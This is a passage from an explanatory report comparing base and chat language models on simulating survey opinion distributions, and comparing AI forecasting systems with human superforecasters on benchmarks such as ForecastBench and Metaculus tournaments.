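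The newest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates but did not reproduce the disagreement within either group. The base models were closest to people who were moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and well-off people.

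Telling a model which group to represent helped only modestly. On 500 contentious questions, Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of naming a group and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models moved closer to the assigned group's opinions, but they improved by similar amounts for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

The base models' better scores may show only that they avoided the tuned models' extreme answers. The highest score in the ideology comparison went to ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models and the only model that did not improve when a group was named. Both results are what we would expect from a model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options whatever the question. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that a uniform guess has a normalised error of 0.178 on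 the contentious questions, which corresponds to a score of 0.822. The two sets of questions overlap only partly, but a score near 0.82 is weak evidence that a model knows what Americans think.

### Answering as people, or describing them

Santurkar and colleagues could not be sure which base and post-trained models belonged together, since the companies had published little about their training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 four-option questions about economic inequality from a September 2019 Pew survey. Each model had to reproduce the answers of the general public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with upper incomes.

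For emulation, the researchers left the answer options out of the prompt. Base models continued an interview transcript that stopped just before the participant's reply. To make the participant a Democrat, the transcript included an earlier question and answer about politics. The researchers instructed chat models to simulate a survey participant with the given attribute. Every model wrote 100 answers to each question, and a separate language model sorted them into the four options. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 74% of a sample of 200, and it could assign 79% to 87% of the base models' answers to an option, depending on the model.

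In the estimation test, base models completed a half-written list of options and shares, while chat models returned a percentage for every option. Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model with no public base version, was only in the estimation test. The table shows the average error over the seven conditions.

| | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
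|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, chat | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | | | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

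The base models reproduced the spread of human opinion better in every pair, under every condition and on both measures, but their errors were still far larger than sampling error alone would produce. With 80 usable answers, a model that perfectly matched the distribution in the earlier inequality example would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.07, compared with roughly 0.25 for the base models.

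The base models beat a uniform guess on Wasserstein distance in 20 of 21 combinations of model and condition, but on total variation in only 11. Like forecast A, they tended to put answers near the right option but not on it. On total variation, all three base models beat the uniform guess for Democrats and for the very liberal, and none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This is partly because conservatives' real answers to these questions were spread more evenly, which made the uniform guess more accurate for them.

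The chat models were mostly better at estimation, and Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly half the error of the uniform guess. The Olmo 7B pair was the exception, and neither version beat the uniform guess on average. Its chat version estimated the public as a whole much better than its base version did (a total variation distance of 0.175 against 0.235), but was much worse at estimating very conservative people (0.370 against 0.268).

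The emulation and estimation columns can also be compared with each other, because someone who wants only the distribution can use either method. For two of the three pairs, the chat model's direct estimate was closer to the truth than the distribution the base model produced by emulation. The base model's advantage therefore matters mainly to someone who needs the individual answers, such as a researcher testing an open-ended question before putting it to real people.

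The emulation result has some limitations. The models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, while the survey dates from 2019. The judge discarded up to a fifth of the base models' answers, and these may have differed from the rest. The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked the result by reading answer-letter probabilities from several sizes of Qwen3, and the base model was closer to the survey at every size. But with this method, the 14B base model's answers were little better than a uniform guess, possibly because it favoured certain positions in the list.

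### Do models know which groups differ?

A model could match the opinions of the public as a whole and still give every group the same opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked for this by measuring the total variation distance between each pair of their six groups, first in the survey and then in the emulated answers. The base models understated the differences between groups, which averaged about 70% of their real size, and the chat models roughly doubled them.

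The 70% figure probably overstates how well the base models did. Two samples of 80 answers from the same distribution differ by about 0.10 by chance, and averaging over questions does not remove this excess because a distance cannot be negative. Some of the difference the base models showed between groups must therefore be sampling noise.

The researchers also checked whether the pairs of groups that were far apart in the survey were also far apart in the models. The rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.75 for the base models and between 0.35 and 0.59 for the chat models, but the base and chat versions of Olmo 32B were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.59. There are only 15 pairs, drawn from six groups, four of them political, so a model could do well by reproducing only how left and right differ on economics.

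*Population Fidelity* separates these properties more carefully. It divides World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by age, sex, education and other traits, then scores a model on accuracy (how close its answers for each group are to the real ones), adaptability (whether the groups differ by the right amount) and structure (whether the right groups differ).

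An invented example in the paper has three equal-sized groups, A, B and C, whose average opinions are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. All three imaginary models below exactly reproduce the opinions of the whole population.

| Imaginary model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the groups' averages apart, to 3.3, 5 and 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
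| Swaps the opinions of B and C | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined score is the geometric mean of its parts, so it is zero if any part is zero. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these models.

Real models had failures like those in this example. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 but the median structure score was 0.06, and structure was the weakest part in 159 combinations. Most of the models were chat models. Without further training, the models made groups too similar in 43 of 52 combinations, and they exaggerated differences between groups only on religious attendance and social trust.

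This seems to conflict with the doubled differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found, but the choice of groups may explain it. Knowing that someone is "very conservative" greatly helps a model predict their views on taxes, whereas knowing that someone is a 60-year-old widow with a middling education barely helps it predict how happy she is. A model can therefore exaggerate the differences between political groups and still miss almost all of the differences tied to other traits.

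The few base models in *Population Fidelity* served only as references, and they did not do much better. In Mixtral 8x7B's answers, groups differed in happiness by only 29% of the real amount. The paper also compared OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, with GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer chat model, on 120 combinations of question and demographic category. Terra was better on structure, which measures whether variation appears in the right places, in 109 of them. It was better on adaptability, which measures whether the amount of variation is realistic, in only 25, and davinci-002 was usually more realistic. The models differ in age and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

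The strongest chat models also have difficulty estimating differences between whole societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios, each a behaviour such as laughing or flirting in a particular situation. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

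The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity, which would be another case of reporting bias.

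Prompting in the local language helped modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a clean test because participants in both countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. A general reluctance to give extreme numbers can't explain why the models' ratings differed so little between societies, because within a single society the models spread their ratings over a wider range than people did.

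These estimates came from chat models and understated the differences between populations, whereas chat models that emulated Pew's political groups exaggerated the differences between those groups. So a chat model that estimates better than a base model may still misjudge how populations differ. No one has run the norms test on matched pairs of base and chat models.

### What real survey answers can repair

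If post-training distorts a model's opinions, training on real answers might restore them. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers from each of 22 American groups. They trained models on 3,229 Pew survey questions to predict each group's distribution of answers, using a form of log loss. They tested the models on 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

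| Llama 2 7B, normalised Wasserstein error | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model, before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model, before training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model, after training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| A fresh sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, the base model was barely better than a uniform guess, and the chat model was much worse because it gave most of its probability to one letter. After training on a few thousand questions, they were almost level on the Pew questions, so the damage from post-training is largely reversible, at least for this small model. But the chat model was still clearly worse on the unfamiliar survey.

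The training also taught the base model to use the group label. Before training, changing the education level named in the prompt did not change the model's answers the way real answers differ between those levels. After training, the pattern resembled the real one, even for education levels missing from the training data. When Suh and colleagues trained a base model only on each group's most common answer, its error on the Pew questions was still 0.163, compared with 0.106 for the model trained on the full distribution of answers.

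Training on survey data does not always help. *Population Fidelity* tested CultureLLM, a method that trains a model on a country's typical answers to survey questions. The researchers adapted six models to Germany and to Mexico, and the average combined score fell slightly in both cases. Mexican training moved the models towards the average Mexican opinion, but it did not make them better at reproducing how Mexicans differ from one another, and the models' variation between groups shrank.

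An easier remedy is to correct the model's output without changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that converts the share a model gives an option into the share that people gave it. The paper tests 15 models on three surveys, and its best-known results come from chat models such as Claude 3.5. The correction improved the match in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten distributions of human answers were often enough to fit the regression.

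Before the correction, models generally scored higher when they stated a distribution (about 80 on average) than when their sampled answers were counted (about 64). Afterwards, both methods averaged near 85. The regression could produce such gains even if the models lacked the relevant information, because when it finds nothing useful in their answers it returns the same share for every option, which amounts to a uniform guess. On the World Values Survey, without demographic information in the prompt, nine of the 15 main settings ended with exactly the same corrected score, 80.3, although their original scores were far apart. In those settings, the regression probably made no use of the model's answers. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that the correction made the match worse for some demographic groups.

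### Why post-training might remove variety

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the chat models' lack of variety. One draws on the persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters and post-training settles it into one, the assistant. On this view, a chat model answering as a Republican is an assistant playing a Republican, and the same assistant plays every other participant. That assistant would also be good at estimation, because its role is to report what it knows.

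The other explanation is that post-training lowers the entropy of the output, concentrating probability on fewer continuations, with no character involved. If post-training cubed a base model's probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, a distribution of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. This explanation is also consistent with good estimation, since a model can be very sure of writing a moderate percentage, as on the census tasks.

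The exaggerated differences between groups fit the persona account, since an actor playing a Republican is likely to produce a caricature, but lower entropy can also produce them. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, the gap is 20 points. Cubing each group's shares for and against, then rescaling them to total 100%, lowers the entropy and changes support to 77% and 23%, a gap of 54 points. The same calculation can shrink the gap when both groups have majorities on the same side. Support of 90% and 70% becomes almost 100% and 93%, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 7.

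One could test this using only the existing answers, by dividing the survey questions into those where two groups have the same most common answer and those where they don't. If low entropy alone explains the exaggeration, chat models should exaggerate group differences mainly where the most common answers differ, and shrink them where the most common answers match. If the models reproduce stereotypes, they should exaggerate differences on both kinds of question.

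Raising the sampling temperature is another way to test the entropy account. The right temperature exactly undoes a uniform sharpening, so a temperature of 3 would turn 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% back into the original shares. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so if a chat model's most common answer differs from its base model's, something other than sharpening has happened. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the chat models at a temperature of 1.5, and the chat models' answers still had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as the base models' answers. This is only slight evidence against the entropy account, because 1.5 may have been too low (Kadavath and colleagues needed 2.5 to correct a chat model on exam questions) and because temperature in free text acts on each word, not on the opinion that the whole answer expresses.

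Swapping the two models' prompts would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role it plays. One could give the chat model the bare interview transcript, without chat formatting, and have the base model continue a transcript in which an AI assistant pretends to be a survey participant. Under the persona account, the chat model should regain some variety and the base model should lose some. If the chat model's loss of variety comes only from sharper probabilities, swapping the prompts should matter little.

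Researchers could also look for the stage of training at which the variety disappears, as Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest, and check whether a chat model's different simulated participants share the same internal representations. In the OLMo-2 results, variety fell further at every stage of post-training, but the models in that experiment were not prompted to answer as people. Lovering and colleagues' marble experiment is perhaps the best evidence so far for the entropy account, because GPT-4o put almost all its probability on one colour even though it had no persona to play.

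## How do models compare with human forecasters on future events?

The best AI systems trailed human forecasters badly in 2022 and were roughly level with professionals by 2026. Developers built nearly all of these systems on chat models, and most could search the news. Unlike a census or survey question, a question about a future event has no answer when a researcher puts it to a model, so researchers also compare the model's forecasts with those of people who had similar information. Forecasting sites make this possible because they store dated probabilities from many users and score them once the outcome is known.

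### From Autocast to the first news-reading systems

In 2022, Zou, Xiao and colleagues introduced Autocast in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. It contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting sites and more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by date so that a model could read only what people could have read at the time. The researchers trained small pretrained models, T5 and GPT-2, on older questions and tested them on questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. On yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the best model was right 65% of the time and the human crowd 92%. News helped a little. The best model read ten articles per question, while the largest T5 model without articles was right 60% of the time.

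GPT-4, a chat model, also did badly against a live crowd. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered it in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 human forecasters. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, and the median human forecast from the same day scored 0.07. With so few questions, the researchers could not distinguish GPT-4's accuracy from that of someone who always said 50%. GPT-4 saw only the background text that Metaculus supplied and, for some questions, the crowd's median, whereas people could follow the news. Schoenegger and Park found no significant evidence that training on human feedback had pulled GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%.

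*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of 14 instruction-tuned models on 914 questions that opened after the models' training data ended. Without news, the best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, while the crowd scored 0.149. Most of the models scored around 0.25 or worse. Asking the models to reason before answering improved Gemini Pro's score from 0.243 to 0.230 but worsened Llama 2 13B's from 0.226 to 0.268.

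Halawi and colleagues then built a system that wrote search queries, collected articles published before the simulated forecast date, discarded irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. Language models read the summaries, reasoned and gave forecasts, which the system averaged after dropping extreme values. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. The full system scored 0.179. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, it about matched the crowd, scoring 0.238 against 0.240, but both were only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would have scored.

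### How ForecastBench works

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful for testing forecasts as developers train new models on later text, which can reveal the answers. Karger and colleagues therefore designed ForecastBench to include only questions about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, now issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from regularly updated data, for example whether riots in the Philippines would be more frequent than their average over the previous year. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

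In July 2024, the researchers recruited 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in an hour, and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, who had nine days. The table gives each group's median forecast and the scores of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same 200 questions.

| Brier score, 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Average |
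|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Newer models answer different questions than the 2024 panel did, so their raw Brier scores are hard to compare. The institute now adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's squared error. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates how hard each question was.

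By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. They rescale the adjusted scores to look like ordinary Brier scores. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. They projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

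Copying market prices from its prompt contributed a lot to GPT-4.5's result. On market questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure. The institute has a second leaderboard for models without tools or market prices, which Bastani and colleagues consider the better measure of the models' ability on market questions.

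### Did AI reach parity in 2026?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the leading system came from the company Cassi AI. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Tests of whether AI systems and superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but do not demonstrate it.

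Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considered especially important. Language models have an advantage at looking up figures and working out base rates, which help on dataset questions, while market questions more often concern one-off events.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores come from one exercise in 2024, while AI developers keep improving their systems. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. This second objection is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions from about the middle of the nine days. The reply also notes that some market questions are really about data, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at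 the World Cup.

Good Judgment's strongest point is that the institute's July post did not say whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly follow market prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to the system's own output, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

One respondent to a February 2026 survey, described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that with enough AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined this problem using 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. The adjusted score subtracts the market's error, so an entry that beats the market scores below zero. Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly worse than the market,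 and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests at once.

Two entries beat the market before the correction. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median had −0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on much the same data. However, the superforecasters' lead is based on only 57 questions.

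Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters were shown, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days later. On questions where both prices are known, the later one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. An entry that just repeated the price in its prompt would therefore seem to score about 0.008 worse than the market, and some of the 442 entries may have done no worse than that. Dominus's other comparison avoids this problem by using the price shown. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying that price.

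The institute also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on the leaderboard's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Without the price, the models' median score was 51.5, only slightly above the score for always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9.

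The institute and Dominus are therefore answering different questions, and both can be right. The best AI system looks about as accurate as the superforecasters of 2024, and both may be slightly more accurate than the market. Most AI entries are less accurate than the market. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a much more direct comparison with humans.

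### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus has bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, so its comparisons don't rely on old human scores. Its bot tournaments compare a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them.

A head-to-head score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The bots would score −20 if they gave the outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%.

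| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports these figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and calls the summer difference far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't show that the two teams are equally good. Metaculus gave the same warning about the spring results, when the teams shared 99 questions and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals scored better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

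Individual professionals kept their lead over the bots for longer. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots also vary widely in quality. Wilson's combined forecast from all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots, support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, with the summer contest still under way. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company whose own bot came third in the spring Cup. But a Cup has only about 50 questions. According to a calculation cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster with a good deal of random error would beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments of that length.

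Rankings can also overstate a bot's skill, because many human entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, below the middle.

### Almost nobody has tested a base model

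Almost all of these results come from post-trained models. Karger and colleagues describe the models in their first round as "instruction-following chat models". Halawi and colleagues list only instruction-following models in a table headed "pre-trained models". The Metaculus bots ran on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually with a news search. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) says an AI superforecaster is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through research, and calls the unmodified chat models "base models".

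There seems to be no published test of a matched pair on resolved event questions, and none of the main forecasting benchmarks includes one. The closest evidence comes from a GPT-3 experiment, *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions* (2022), which Zou and colleagues credit to Kirk Bonde. He collected 788 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and wrote a completion prompt. It began with a statement that a knowledgeable and modest analyst had assigned likelihoods to some events. Three example events followed, with likelihoods of 43%, 64% and 55%, and then the question, with a blank for GPT-3 to fill in.

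GPT-3 gave a readable number for 770 questions, and its mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the Metaculus community. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and picking numbers at random between 0% and 100% would score about 0.33 on average, whatever the outcomes. Many of the events had happened before GPT-3's training, which should have given it an advantage.

Kirk Bonde's result is weak evidence about base models because it shows little more than that one prompt failed on one model. He used "the most powerful DaVinci engine", which in 2022 could have meant an instruction-tuned version. He also had the model write a percentage, and base models later gave badly calibrated answers to exam questions when tested this way. A reader suggested comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead, as Sempere did with GPT-3, but Kirk Bonde didn't report trying this.

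The T5 and GPT-2 models in Autocast are also relevant because they were not trained as assistants. But Zou and colleagues trained them on forecasting questions, and the largest system had 4.3 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how well a large base model would forecast without such training. Beyond this there are only guesses, such as the prediction by Tao Lin, the commenter under dynomight's post, that chat models would nearly always fail at forecasting and that base models would "fail slightly less".

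### What search and reasoning add

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still forecast poorly because it lacks recent news. Suppose 30% of a set of bills will pass. A model that knows only this rate and gives every bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. News reports then show that half of the bills have lost their main sponsor and have a 10% chance of passing, while the others have a 50% chance. A forecaster who has read the news scores (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, which is 0.04 better, and the model cannot close that gap through better calibration.

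Post-training teaches a model to find such news itself. Astral Codex Ten describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the number of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in fees, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. This requires a model to write queries, choose what to open and stop when it has enough information. Developers train chat models on tasks like these, whereas a base model would mostly continue the text of whatever page it was given.

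A base model could still use news that another program has collected. The summaries that Halawi and colleagues prepared could go into a completion prompt just as well as into a chat. Giving both models in a matched pair the same articles would make the comparison fair, since neither would have to search.

Evidence on whether search improves forecasts is mixed. Halawi and colleagues' system improved the score from 0.208 to 0.179, but it used fine-tuning and averaging as well as search. In the first round of ForecastBench, access to news did not improve the models' scores. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, eleven bots running the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups had scores too close to tell apart. So the choice of search setup may matter less than the choice of model.

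Reasoning probably also favours post-trained models. Metaculus prompts its bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In the spring tournament, the GPT-5.2 bot with high reasoning effort scored 8.6 and the one without it scored 6.5, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Base models can also reason step by step, but they lose much of their good calibration when they do, as Nakkiran and colleagues found on mathematics questions.

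### Training on resolved outcomes

Researchers can also train a model directly on how events turned out. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model. For each example, their software froze a collection of news at some date and wrote a question about a later event. The model read only the earlier news, reasoned and gave a probability. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at later articles to determine what had happened, and the forecast received a reward:

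reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. This is the pretraining log loss with its sign reversed, but it depends on what happened rather than what people wrote, so reporting bias does not affect it in the same way.

Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each question. Training subtracted the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward, then made the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind below-average forecasts less likely. The table shows an invented example in which the event has a true chance of 30%.

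| Forecast | Relative reward if it happens | Relative reward if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.55 | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| 30% | −0.14 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| 40% | +0.14 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| 60% | +0.55 | −0.41 | −0.13 |

If the event happens, training on that one outcome strengthens the 60% forecast, the worst of the four. Over many such questions, training strengthens the 30% forecast the most, because the log score is a proper scoring rule.

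The usual version of this training method also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that this can shift the probability the model learns to report. In the example, the rewards have a larger standard deviation when the event happens (0.40) than when it doesn't (0.26), so dividing by the standard deviation gives too little weight to the cases where it happens. Under their formula, the probability the model learns to report falls from 30% to about 22%. Both teams leave out the division.

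Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. On 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its expected calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also did better than Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size and had a Brier score of 0.211. But before training, the model was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve.

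In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper scoring rules as the reward and tested them on 965 questions, 28.5% of which resolved yes. Training with the log score produced the best calibration, reducing the ECE from 0.110 to 0.043. That model was only slightly better at telling which events would happen, with the AUC rising from 0.725 to 0.741. All the trained versions gave low probabilities more often, which suits a set of questions that mostly resolve no.

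Some of the gain from training on real outcomes may not come from the outcomes themselves. In a 2025 experiment with Phi-4, Turtel and colleagues also trained a control model on randomly shuffled outcomes. On 2,300 questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.221, the model trained on real outcomes scored 0.200, and the control scored 0.214. The control therefore achieved a third of the improvement without any real information about events, although its gain of 0.007 could also be noise.

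*ALPHABET* extends the method to search. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a post-trained model, to search for articles, read them and report probabilities on several dates before each event resolved. Their questions can have more than two answers, so the Brier score adds the squared errors over all the options. A uniform guess among four options scores 0.75. Uniform guesses scored 0.771 and 0.680 on two sets of questions from March to May 2026.

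| Brier score over all options | Uniform guess | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

Before training, the model was only 5% better than a uniform guess on Forecast-Dojo and 10% better on FutureX. Training raised these margins to 19% and 22%. To find out why, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence that different versions of the model had gathered. The trained model found better evidence and made better probability estimates from it.

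### What is left for an untuned base model?

A base model could provide a first estimate from the question alone, before any research. Chat models could be better at this. The four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested on prediction-market questions only modestly beat a constant forecast at the base rate, and the ForecastBench models that weren't given prices barely beat 50%. A base model might be better calibrated, but it would lack the news too, and for many dataset questions a forecaster can calculate the rate from published figures instead.

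A base model could also be the starting point for training on outcomes. Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air had all been post-trained, which can damage calibration, and outcome training may partly repair that damage. If so, a base model should need less correction, provided it can learn to read evidence and reason. Training a base model and its post-trained version on the same resolved questions would test this.

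Another possible use is to average a base model's forecasts with those of a stronger system. The Brier score of an equal-weight average is

(A + B)/2 − D/4

where A and B are the two Brier scores and D is the mean squared difference between the forecasts. If a chat system with search scores 0.17 and a base model scores 0.21, the average beats the chat system only when D is above 0.08, which means that the two forecasts typically differ by more than 28 percentage points. If the base model gets only a tiny weight, D has to exceed 0.04, or about 20 points.

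Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one can sometimes improve the combined forecast. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, but a combination scored 0.146. In the Metaculus tournaments, though, adding weaker bots to the best ten made the team worse. Combining a base model with its own chat version may add little, because the two learned from the same text and probably share many errors. A model from a different developer would be more likely to make different mistakes.

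## How much of the apparent foresight is memory?

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test forecasters on questions that have already resolved, a method called backtesting. But the answers may have been in the model's training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem by using only questions about future events, but several of the other tests described so far rely on resolved questions.

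Remembering even a few outcomes can make a forecaster look skilled. Suppose 30% of the questions in a test resolve yes. A forecaster who always says 30% has a Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster also remembers the outcomes of one in five questions and gives those questions 0% or 100%, the score falls to 0.168. This 20% reduction in error comes entirely from memory, and it is larger than the 15% by which the best Claude model beat a constant forecast on Polymarket questions.

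### How answers leak into a test

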